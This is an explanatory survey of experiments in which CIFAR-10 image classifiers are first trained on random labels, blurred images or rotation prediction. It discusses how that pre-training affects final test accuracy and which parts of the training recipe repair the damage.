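# Pre-training a CIFAR-10 network on random labels, blurred images or rotation prediction: effects on later accuracy

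## The pre-train-then-train test and what it can separate

Pre-training means training a neural network on one task before training it on another. Engineers mostly do it to improve the final network, but researchers have also used it as an experimental test. They train a small image classifier for a while on a deliberately altered task, such as fitting scrambled labels, classifying blurred images or predicting how an image has been rotated. Then they train it normally and compare it with a network that skipped the altered stage. If the two networks differ, the altered stage probably had a lasting effect on the weights. Because the researchers chose what the altered task would lack, they can infer a fair amount about what caused that effect.

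### CIFAR-10 and the vocabulary of training

Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and neither the automobile class nor the truck class includes pickup trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network takes 3,072 numbers as input and predicts one of the ten classes.

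A neural network computes its answer through layers of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are its weights. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small filters over the image and reuse the same weights at every position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) has separate weights for every pixel.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to set the weights. It takes a small random batch of images, often 128, calculates how the error on that batch would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each such step is called an iteration, and a full pass through the 50,000 training images, about 390 iterations at that batch size, is called an epoch. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and most recipes start it high and lower it on a schedule.

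Recipes usually add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and weight decay, which pulls all the weights a little towards zero. They usually also add data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images each time they come up, for instance by flipping them left to right or shifting the crop by a few pixels.

Test accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the finished network classifies correctly. Random guessing gets 10%. The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's accuracy on its training images and on the test images.

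### Fitting random labels

The random-label task comes from an experiment with no second training stage. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked why networks with far more weights than training images still do well on new images. They adapted the randomisation test from statistics, in which researchers deliberately destroy a relationship in the data and repeat the same procedure to see what changes. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random class and kept it fixed throughout training, so a picture of a dog might always be labelled "airplane". Nothing in the pictures predicts these labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual images.

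They also randomised only a fraction of the labels in some runs. In others they scrambled the pixels, with either one rearrangement for the whole dataset or a fresh one for each image, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. They kept the network, optimiser and learning-rate schedule the same.

The networks fitted all of it. These are the CIFAR-10 figures with augmentation and weight decay switched off:

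| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

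With true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Random pixels were quicker to fit than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues guess that this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of similar things, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label. Weight decay did not stop the Inception network or the MLPs from memorising random labels, but AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them.

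### Why this was awkward for theory

The older explanation for small generalisation gaps relied on capacity, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes as roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit any training sample. Under the classical theorem, if a class has finite capacity and there is enough data, the training error of every model in the class is probably close to its true error. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. A network that does well in training should then do well on new images, provided that its class is not too flexible.

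Random labels break the proviso. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, has a definition that is almost the experiment itself. For a class of models $H$ and images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\hat{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

where a coin flip makes each $\sigma_i$ either $+1$ or $-1$. In words: label the images at random, find the model in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average that best agreement over many random labellings. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the bound that follows for two-class problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

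$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \hat{R}_n(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the class can fit any random labelling, $\hat{R}_n(H)$ is about 1, and the inequality only bounds the true error below some number larger than 1, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for two-class versions of the problem. Becker and colleagues still use random labels to measure memorisation. They attach an extra output layer that has to predict random labels while the rest of the network trains on the true ones, and they use that layer's accuracy as the measure.

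Uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training example is swapped, fails for a different reason. It depends only on the training algorithm, so it is the same for true and random labels. It therefore cannot explain why the small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorisation needs surprisingly few weights. A two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ images of $d$ numbers each, which for CIFAR-10 means about 103,000 weights. The proof is short:

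1. Pick a direction $a$ along which the $n$ images project to $n$ different points on a line.
2. Put a threshold $b_j$ just before the $j$-th point, and let hidden unit $j$ output $\max(\langle a, x\rangle - b_j, 0)$. That output is zero for every image that comes before the threshold.
3. Write down the outputs of all units on all images as an $n \times n$ matrix. It is triangular with nonzero entries on the diagonal, so it has an inverse, and solving one linear system gives output weights that produce any labels whatsoever.

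The theorem proves only that such weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary SGD finds weights with the same effect fairly easily.

### The 2021 restatement and the argument since

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the paper, turns the randomisation test into a general one that rejects any proposed measure of generalisation whose values on the true data and the randomised data agree. It also informally defines "effective capacity" as the size of the set of models that the training procedure can reach, which may be much smaller than the set the architecture can express.

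The new introduction made a milder claim. In the original, the experiments ruled out "all of VC-dimension, Rademacher complexity, and uniform stability" as explanations (VC dimension is another measure of capacity), while in the new one they ruled out "several standard generalization bounds". The new version also added a comparison with the Perceptron, a linear classifier from 1958, to argue that theorems from the 1960s covered generalisation in that simple case but do not carry over to stacks of nonlinear layers. A closing survey listed tighter bounds and the finding that fitting even noisy examples need not hurt a very large model.

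Later writers mostly interpret the result in this narrower sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as evidence that bounds based on architecture alone are too weak, and warns against concluding that deep networks cannot generalise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is more dismissive of the puzzle. It argues that there is no need to shrink the class of models, because PAC-Bayes bounds, which build in a prior preference for some solutions over others, are informative even for models with billions of weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations based on preferences among individual models. They think that calling the preferred models "simple" makes these explanations seem to have the support of the classical theorem, when no new theorem has been supplied to justify them.

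Test accuracy depends heavily on which of the many networks that fit the training set perfectly SGD reaches. Zhang and colleagues worked out which one it reaches for linear models with at least as many weights as training images, and their derivation relies on the weights starting at zero. Each SGD step adds a multiple of a training image to the weight vector, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of training images. Only one such sum fits the labels perfectly, and it is the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

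Now suppose someone first trains that linear model on random labels with the same images. Those steps also add multiples of the same images to the weights, so later training to a perfect fit on the true labels gives exactly the same weights as training without this first step. If random-label pre-training does have a lasting effect in a deep network, the cause must be either something the linear model lacks, such as layers whose features change during training, or training that stops short of a perfect fit.

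### The protocol and its controls

The pre-train-then-train test adds the missing second stage. In the simplest version, from *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020), a randomly initialized network first trains on the altered task (the pre-training task) for a chosen number of epochs. It then trains on CIFAR-10 with true labels using the normal recipe (main training), with the pre-trained weights as its initial weights. The control is the same network given main training directly from random weights.

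The comparison is easy to spoil, and different groups have guarded against different problems. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) followed the altered stage, however long it lasted, with 160 epochs of clean images. The control got the same number, so a worse result cannot come from less clean training.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) controlled for weight size in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* Training tends to make weights larger, which changes how far each later step effectively moves the network, so they scaled the weights back to their original norms after pre-training. They also used different photographs in the two stages, so the network couldn't get a head start from having memorised particular pictures.

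The recipe for main training also matters. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, ran main training with plain SGD and again with augmentation, weight decay and momentum. They used standard learning-rate schedules because a few iterations at a very large learning rate might move a network away from a bad start on their own.

### What each altered task takes away

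To imitate a cataract, Achille and colleagues blurred each image by shrinking it from 32x32 to 8x8 pixels and enlarging it back to its original size. This removes fine texture but keeps overall shape and colour.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) introduced rotation prediction, which trains a network to predict whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The applied rotation serves as the label, so no human annotation is needed. Gidaris and colleagues argue that a network can hardly do this without recognising objects and their parts, since detecting that a horse is upside down takes some idea of where its legs go. Right-angle turns need only flips and transpositions of the pixel grid, so they leave no resizing artefacts that the network could use to identify the angle.

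| Pre-training task | What it keeps | What it removes or distorts | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Images intact | Any link between image and label; the labels actively mislead | Liu and colleagues; Maennel and colleagues; Frankle and colleagues |
| Rotation prediction | Images intact, apart from the turn | True class labels, which are absent | Gidaris and colleagues; Frankle and colleagues |
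| 4x blur | True labels, coarse shape and colour | Fine detail | Achille and colleagues; Frankle and colleagues |
| Blur plus rotation prediction | Coarse shape and colour | Fine detail and true labels | Frankle and colleagues |
| Label permutation | Images, and which images belong together | Only the names of the classes | Achille and colleagues |
| White noise | Input size | The image itself, and so anything a label could refer to | Achille and colleagues |

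Frankle and colleagues describe these differences using two distributions. The first, $p(x)$, is the distribution of the images $x$: which edges, colours and shapes occur, and how often. The second, $p(y|x)$, is the distribution of the label $y$ given the image, which a classifier is trained to estimate. Random labels don't change $p(x)$, but they make $p(y|x)$ one in ten for every class, whatever the image shows. Rotation prediction uses $p(x)$ but not $p(y|x)$.

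Blurring is meant to change $p(x)$, but it also makes the label given the image less certain, because a blurred cat is harder to tell from a blurred dog. A network trained on random labels lacks the correct labels and also has to fit specific wrong ones, so a poor result could reflect either the missing information or the misleading information. Rotation prediction helps separate these two explanations because it withholds the true labels without contradicting them.

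### Learned structure and imposed structure

Here, learned structure means the regularities that the weights pick up from the images or labels during training. Imposed structure is whatever people fix from outside: the architecture, the initial weights, the choice of pre-training task, augmentation, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much imposed structure can matter. Their small Inception network and three-layer MLP trained on the same images and labels and both reached perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracies differed by 33 points. Adding random crops to the Inception recipe raised its test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31% with no new photographs.

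Learned and imposed structure are not always easy to separate. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out of their experiments because it acts as a weak supervisory signal. Always giving two crops of one picture the same label in effect tells the network that they belong together. Rotation prediction also involves both kinds of structure. The network learns regularities from the images, but people chose the task knowing that photographers tend to hold the camera upright. Changing one thing at a time separates the two more cleanly. Comparing pre-training tasks with a fixed architecture and recipe mostly tests the effect of learned structure, while comparing recipes after the same pre-training tests the effect of imposed structure.

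### Four meanings of "later accuracy"

Researchers have measured the after-effects of pre-training in four ways. The most familiar is final test accuracy, which Liu and colleagues and Achille and colleagues used. It is measured after main training, which can repair or overwrite the effects of pre-training, so any effect on final accuracy has lasted through a lot of further training.

Frankle and colleagues measure accuracy after pruning instead. They train a network to the end, delete the fifth of its remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from an earlier point (rewinding), and repeat. Eight rounds leave about 17% of the weights. To test pre-training, they rewind to the end of pre-training. Poor starting weights reduce the small subnetwork's accuracy more visibly than the full network's, so this measure can reveal differences that don't show up in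 the full network's final accuracy.

Maennel and colleagues measure how quickly the training curve rises once main training begins. This speed depends on how easily SGD can get from the pre-trained weights to a good fit, but a network that fits quickly won't necessarily generalise well. They found that random-label pre-training can both help and hurt.

Gidaris and colleagues test frozen features by fixing the pre-trained layers, training a new classifier on their outputs, and comparing the result with the same kind of classifier trained on layers with random, untrained weights. This test comes closest to a direct measure of what the network learned in pre-training, because main training cannot change the frozen layers. The result depends on which layer's outputs the classifier uses, since the late layers may have specialised in predicting rotation angles while the early ones detect edges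 and textures that any image task could use. A network with poor late layers can score badly on frozen features and still have good final test accuracy, because SGD can change those layers during main training.

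## Test accuracy after training on random labels first

Training on random labels first can greatly reduce a deep network's final test accuracy, but the effect depends on the recipe used for the main training. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on random labels and then on the true CIFAR-10 labels. With plain SGD, it classified every training image correctly but only 56.0% of the test images, compared with 84.8% for the same network started from random weights. With the usual CIFAR-10 recipe, both versions reached 95.3%. In contrast, a linear model that starts from zero weights reaches the same solution whether or not it fits random labels first.

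### Building a bad starting point

Liu and colleagues wanted a start that was as bad as possible, and they built it like this:

1. Make $R$ copies of every training image.
2. In each copy, set a random subset of the pixels to zero (10% of them in the runs that varied $R$).
3. Give every copy its own random class.
4. Train the network from random weights with plain SGD until it gets all the copies right, or as many as that architecture can manage.

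Nothing here uses the true labels, which matters for their argument later on. They call the resulting weights an adversarial initialization.

Step 3 can give two copies of the same photograph different labels, such as "frog" and "truck", even though the copies differ only in which pixels are missing. The network can fit both only if its output depends on which pixels are missing. Ordinary data augmentation, by contrast, gives altered copies of a picture the same label. This starting point is therefore worse than plain random labels, which correspond roughly to $R = 1$. When Liu and colleagues raised $R$ on CIFAR-10, test accuracy after plain SGD fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. With the full recipe, $R$ had no visible effect. They did not raise $R$ very high because the computation needed to build the starting point grows in proportion to it.

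The experiments all used four convolutional architectures (VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-40) and four datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), CINIC-10 (90,000 training images) and a subset of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32x32 pixels. Each combination had five runs with different random seeds.

For the main training, they compared plain SGD with what they call state-of-the-art SGD, which adds random crops and flips, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, both versions used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1 for 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

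### What each part of the recipe repairs

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they also tried every combination of the three additions. These are the average test accuracies:

| Main training | From random weights | After random labels | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
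| Augmentation + weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation + momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| Weight decay + momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

All sixteen versions fitted at least 99.99% of the training images, so training accuracy does not reveal the 28.8-point drop in test accuracy in the first row. The networks also reached a perfect fit about as quickly after pre-training on random labels as they did from random weights.

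A global minimum is a set of weights that brings the training loss (the error measure that SGD lowers) as low as it can go. A network that fits every training label is effectively at one. The 56.0% network is at a bad global minimum, because it fits the training set perfectly but does badly on other data. Liu and colleagues found such minima on all their datasets. The drop in test accuracy reached 40 points on CIFAR-100, and DenseNet-40 lost less accuracy than the other architectures.

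A toy experiment, in which a small network had to separate two well-spaced clouds of 50 points each, shows what probably goes wrong. Starting from random weights, SGD found a boundary roughly midway between the clouds. Training on random labels first produced a tangled boundary that ran very close to many points, and it stayed tangled after training on the true labels. Adding weight decay and noisy copies of the points moved the boundary back to the middle.

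The image networks show similar effects. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 had larger weights after pre-training on random labels and then training with plain SGD than after plain SGD alone. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the images also fooled it more easily, as expected if its decision boundaries ran close to the data.

### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues measured the distance between a starting point $W_1$ and an end point $W_2$ as

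$$d(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 - W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_F$, the norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. On CIFAR-10 the distances covered in main training were:

| Network | Random weights, plain SGD | Random labels first, plain SGD | Random weights, full recipe | Random labels first, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 3.7 | 28.7 |
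| ResNet-18 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 8.6 | 36.3 |
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 3.5 | 26.8 |

With plain SGD, the weights of a network that had memorised random labels moved only about 0.2 times their norm before the network fitted the true labels. SGD found a perfect fit near the pre-trained weights and stopped there, which is the clearest evidence for how the damage from random labels survives later training.

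The last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because the distance is divided by the norm of the final weights, which weight decay makes small. If main training only shrank every weight to a thirteenth of its size, the distance would be 12. The distance of 12.4 implies that the norm of the ResNet-18 weights was at least 11 times larger after training on random labels than at the end of main training. The amount of real rearrangement can't be determined from this number, although the rise in accuracy means there must have been a good deal.

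### Is regularisation what repairs the damage?

Regularisation is the general name for anything that makes training prefer some solutions over others regardless of how well they fit the data. Weight decay is the standard example, and Liu and colleagues count augmentation too. In 2019 the popular explanation for why large networks generalise was that SGD itself has a bias towards simple solutions. They argue against giving SGD that much credit:

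1. Anyone can build a bad start without knowing the true labels, so the resulting network must have something wrong with it that has nothing to do with the task.
2. Plain SGD's preference for simple solutions, whatever its strength, does not get the network out of that state.
3. Weight decay and augmentation do get it out. They must therefore affect the whole path of training, by making the bad region look bad even before the network fits the data.

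The third point fits an older result from Zhang and colleagues, whose Inception network still memorised random labels with random cropping (99.93% training accuracy) or with flips and small rotations (99.28%). These regularisers do not make memorisation impossible, so their effect after a random-label start must come from steering SGD once the true labels are back.

Momentum alone cut the drop in test accuracy from 28.8 points to 0.2, which is about the size of the run-to-run variation, while weight decay and augmentation alone each left a drop of around 4 points. Liu and colleagues write that each of the three additions falls somewhat short of full recovery when used alone, which is true of augmentation and weight decay but hardly of momentum. Their conclusion lists momentum alongside regularisation, but their abstract credits only regularisation. People do not usually count momentum as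 regularisation, and it adds no preference for simple solutions to the loss function.

Momentum alone repairs the damage from pre-training on random labels, but the network reaches only 89% test accuracy, whether it starts from the pre-trained weights or from random ones. To reach 95%, it also needs augmentation and weight decay, whichever weights it starts from.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

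Momentum probably works because it makes the steps bigger. At a momentum of 0.9, each gradient's contributions add up to about ten times the original step. Liu and colleagues kept to standard schedules because large learning rates alone might undo a bad start, so their experiments cannot rule out that plain SGD failed just because its steps were too small.

Step size also depends on the size of the weights. Standard ResNets contain normalisation layers that rescale the signals passing through, so that doubling the weights of the layer before them leaves the output unchanged. A step of a given length then changes the network less when the weights are large. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, work with the effective learning rate, which for gradient descent on such a network is

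$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. By this formula, an 11-fold drop in weight norm raises the effective learning rate more than 100-fold. Weight decay may therefore have helped Liu and colleagues' networks partly by making each step count for more, which would give it something in common with momentum.

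Lyle and colleagues tested this idea on convolutional networks first trained on only part of CIFAR-10, which also tends to lower final accuracy. When the rest of the data arrived, they raised the learning rate again and kept rescaling the weights to their original norm. Final accuracy then no longer depended on how much data the network had started with. Raising the learning rate without controlling the norm worked less well. This may be why Liu and colleagues' networks did not recover with plain SGD, even though main training restarted at a learning rate of 0.1. Nobody seems to have run this exact test on networks first trained on random labels.

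### How long a bad start lasts

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of initial weights without random labels, varying only the overall size of the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5 on the paper's scale. A nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 fitted over 99.5% of the training images every time, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs changed almost nothing. The standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, removed the difference and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

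Their explanation is that the number of epochs is the wrong clock. What counts is how much regularising pressure has built up over training, whether from SGD's own noise or from weight decay. For plain SGD and for weight decay of strength $\lambda$ they propose

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda \sum_k \eta_k,$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ the learning rate at step $k$. They derive these from simple linear networks and treat them as a rough guide for real ones. In their runs, a weight-decay clock of 0.94 still left a 17.4-point difference between starts, and a clock of 4.7 brought it below one point.

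Liu and colleagues' schedule fits this surprisingly well. Their runs with only weight decay reach about 3.1 on the same clock, between those two values. These runs recovered partially (83.2% against 87.4%) and unevenly, with a run-to-run spread of 3.7 points, by far the largest in the table. Momentum should multiply the clock by roughly ten, which would put the runs with both weight decay and momentum well past the threshold, and those runs did recover.

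Plain SGD fits less well. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, Das and colleagues' network still showed a difference of 8.1 points between initial scales. With the same learning rate and batch size, Liu and colleagues' network lost 28.8 points after training on random labels first. The architectures and schedules differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that memorised random labels are harder to undo than oversized weights.

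### Escaping with noisy labels

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) used Liu and colleagues' recipe, with 10 copies of each image and 10% of the pixels zeroed, to pre-train a ResNet-18 on random labels. After training on the true labels until it fitted them, the network had a test accuracy of 48%. Surprisingly, adding more wrong labels can get a network out of a bad minimum like this one.

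They then continued training on the true labels but flipped each label with probability 0.2, drawing new flips at every step. They used no augmentation or weight decay. Over 1,000 epochs, the network's test accuracy rose to within one point of the baseline, ordinary SGD from random weights. A second network, which they had trained on the whole dataset at once to a test accuracy of 76%, recovered fully.

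The difference from random-label pre-training is that the wrong labels never stay the same. A network can memorise a fixed wrong label, but it can't memorise one that keeps changing. The argument for why this helps goes in steps:

1. At a perfect fit, the gradient of each training image is zero. Every batch then tells SGD to change nothing, so ordinary SGD stays where it is.
2. Fresh label flips keep pushing the weights in random directions. The pushes average out to zero, so the weights jitter around the minimum.
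3. Jitter raises the loss more where the valley is narrow. Averaged over many steps, this produces a small but steady drift along the valley floor towards places where it is wider.

Damian and colleagues proved a precise version. SGD with label noise behaves as if it were minimising $L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$, where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and

$$\lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\log\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2 L(\theta)\right).$$

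Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the label noise, $B$ the batch size and $\nabla^2 L$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. For small learning rates, $R$ is about a quarter of the total curvature (the trace of that matrix). A higher learning rate, a smaller batch or momentum strengthens the effect, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies $\lambda$ by ten. The theorem assumes that training starts close to a perfect fit, that the learning rate is not too high and that the network is smooth. Networks with the common ReLU units are not smooth, so the experiments provide evidence for cases the theorem doesn't cover.

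This complicates Liu and colleagues' argument, because label noise is neither weight decay nor augmentation, and it regularises only because SGD turns the noise into a drift. Noise in SGD can evidently undo a bad start if it persists after the network fits the data. Momentum presumably helped in Liu and colleagues' runs before the fit was complete, because those runs had no label noise to keep the weights moving afterwards.

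In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved that label noise makes the second layer of a two-layer linear network oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer's weights. The weights begin to align with the true solution only after this shrinking. Label noise thus acts partly like weight decay, which would be useful after a pre-training task that leaves the weights too large. In their experiments, which started from random weights, label noise raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 points.

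A network that starts from random weights can reach high test accuracy without noise in training. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 images at once, which removed batch noise, and reached 95.68% on CIFAR-10 with random augmentation. They still got over 95% when the augmentation wasn't random either. They needed many more steps, a cap on the size of the gradient and explicit penalty terms. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that explicit regularisation can produce the generalisation people attribute to SGD.

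It is less clear that the same method would help a network that has already memorised random labels. The theory that Geiping and colleagues build on describes SGD's implicit bias as a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. Those gradients are all zero when the network fits its training data exactly, so the penalty would have no effect.

### Flat and sharp minima

Damian and colleagues' networks became flatter as they recovered, and their test accuracy closely tracked the total curvature. This supports an old idea that flat minima (where the loss barely changes if the weights shift a little) generalise better than sharp ones. It could explain bad global minima, if random labels leave the network in a sharp minimum and a good training recipe moves it to a flat one.

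In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured how far they could move a trained network's weights in 500 random directions before the training loss exceeded a fixed limit, and computed a volume from those distances. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and added wrongly labelled ones. Networks that also had to fit the wrong labels mostly had much smaller volumes. On the digit dataset MNIST, even about 3% extra bad examples made a clear difference.

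But they also found that adding correctly labelled images had a similar effect. A network trained on the larger dataset looked sharp when measured on the small dataset alone, but it generalised far better than the flat network they got by training on only the small dataset. A sharp minimum can come from memorising wrong labels or from learning from more data, and its volume alone isn't enough to tell which.

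Regularisation does not reliably lead to flat minima either. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with weight decay or augmentation, two of the additions that repaired Liu and colleagues' networks, often end in sharper minima and can still generalise better. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation. They constructed convex problems, whose bowl-shaped loss is much simpler than a neural network's, where flat minima do badly on new data and sharp ones do as well as possible.

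Flatness is probably a useful symptom when comparing networks trained on the same data with similar methods, as in Damian and colleagues' runs. It is unlikely to explain in general why some training recipes undo the effects of random labels and others don't.

### What a network that memorised still contains

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that independently trained networks that perfectly fit the same random labels still disagree substantially on unseen images, and that their predictions depend on their initial weights. The weights that Liu and colleagues pre-trained on random labels must therefore have varied from seed to seed. Test accuracy after plain main training still stayed around 56.0%, with a spread of less than one point, so the damage does not seem to come from one particular solution to the random labels.

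Networks trained on shuffled labels can still hold useful information in their inner layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained networks on datasets with 20% to 100% of the labels shuffled. When only some of the labels were shuffled, test accuracy rose early in training and then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. The researchers then fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of the inner layers, using only the same corrupted labels, and the best of these usually kept much more accuracy than the network itself. In many cases they could also raise the network's own test accuracy by editing the weights of its last layer, without further training.

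With partly correct labels, then, much of the harm comes from how the last layer uses the earlier layers' output. This may not hold for Liu and colleagues' networks, which were pre-trained on entirely random labels. But it does suggest that a network with poor final accuracy can still have useful inner layers, which would help explain how Maennel and colleagues found setups in which random labels speed up later training.

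## Test accuracy after training on blurred or corrupted images first

Training on blurred images first can also cause a lasting loss of test accuracy, even though the labels are correct. Achille and colleagues found that a convolutional network trained too long on blurred CIFAR-10 images had up to three times the test error of one trained only on sharp images, even after another 160 epochs on sharp images. Later work showed that much of the loss depends on the learning rate when training switches to sharp images, and that early blur can improve accuracy on noisy or distorted test images.

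Achille and colleagues took the term "critical period" from biology, where it means a stretch of early life in which poor sensory input causes permanent harm. A cataract in infancy, for instance, can leave a person with poor vision in that eye even after surgery. Biologists attribute critical periods to biochemical changes that make the brain less adaptable. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, so Achille and colleagues suggest that critical periods may come from learning itself.

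### Removing the blur too late

Their main network was an All-CNN, which has only convolutional layers. They trained it with SGD in batches of 128, with weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate that started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch. For the first $t_0$ epochs they used the 4x blur, which they chose over a Gaussian blur because it has a very similar effect and shows more clearly how much information is lost.

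Test accuracy was much lower if the blur stayed beyond roughly epoch 40 to 60, and the drop grew smoothly with $t_0$, the epoch when the blur was removed. A network trained normally improves fastest over about the same epochs.

The experiment does not separate the effects of the blur's duration and timing, so Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs and varied when the blurring started. Final test accuracy fell most when it started around epoch 30. Blurring that started much later did little or no harm, so a network that has already learned from sharp images can tolerate a period of blurred ones.

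The first layer's filters partly explain the lower accuracy. A network trained normally develops many filters that respond to fine detail, while one trained on blurred images develops only smooth filters, and these stay smooth if the blur is removed after the critical period. The network then has few filters that can detect the fine detail in sharp images.

Achille and colleagues repeated the blur experiment with other networks and recipes:

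| Change to the experiment | What happened to the critical period |
|---|---|
| More convolutional layers | The loss of accuracy grew |
| ResNet-18 instead of All-CNN | The critical period was sharper |
| Fully connected network on handwritten digits | It was still there |
| No weight decay | It was shorter and sharper |
| More weight decay | It was longer and less sharp, until the network stopped training properly |
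| Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, instead of SGD | Much the same |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.001 | Similar trend over a longer time scale |

The ResNet result rules out the explanation that the early layers cannot change because the error signal fades before it reaches them, as can happen in very deep networks. ResNets have shortcut connections that carry the signal back more easily, yet their critical period was sharper. Achille and colleagues also measured the gradients directly and found that blur did not shrink them in the first layers late in training and, if anything, seemed to enlarge them.

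Depth does matter, though. Theorists have since found critical periods that depend on it even in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. Weight decay slows training, and Achille and colleagues think it also limits how far the upper layers can change to make up for poor input, which pushes the lower layers to keep learning new features.

### Why blur does more damage than noise

In Achille and colleagues' experiments, training first on upside-down images or consistently swapped class names did no lasting harm. The network quickly reached normal accuracy once the task changed. Both changes leave the images' edges, corners and textures intact, so the early filters remain useful. When the class names are swapped, the network mainly has to adjust its last layer to match the new names.

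They also replaced each training image with a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise, whose label the network had to memorise. They could not use blank images to model blindness, because the network would learn a trivial answer and then be unable to train on anything else. Training on noise first did some lasting damage to test accuracy, but less than training on blurred images did, even though the noise contained no information about CIFAR-10.

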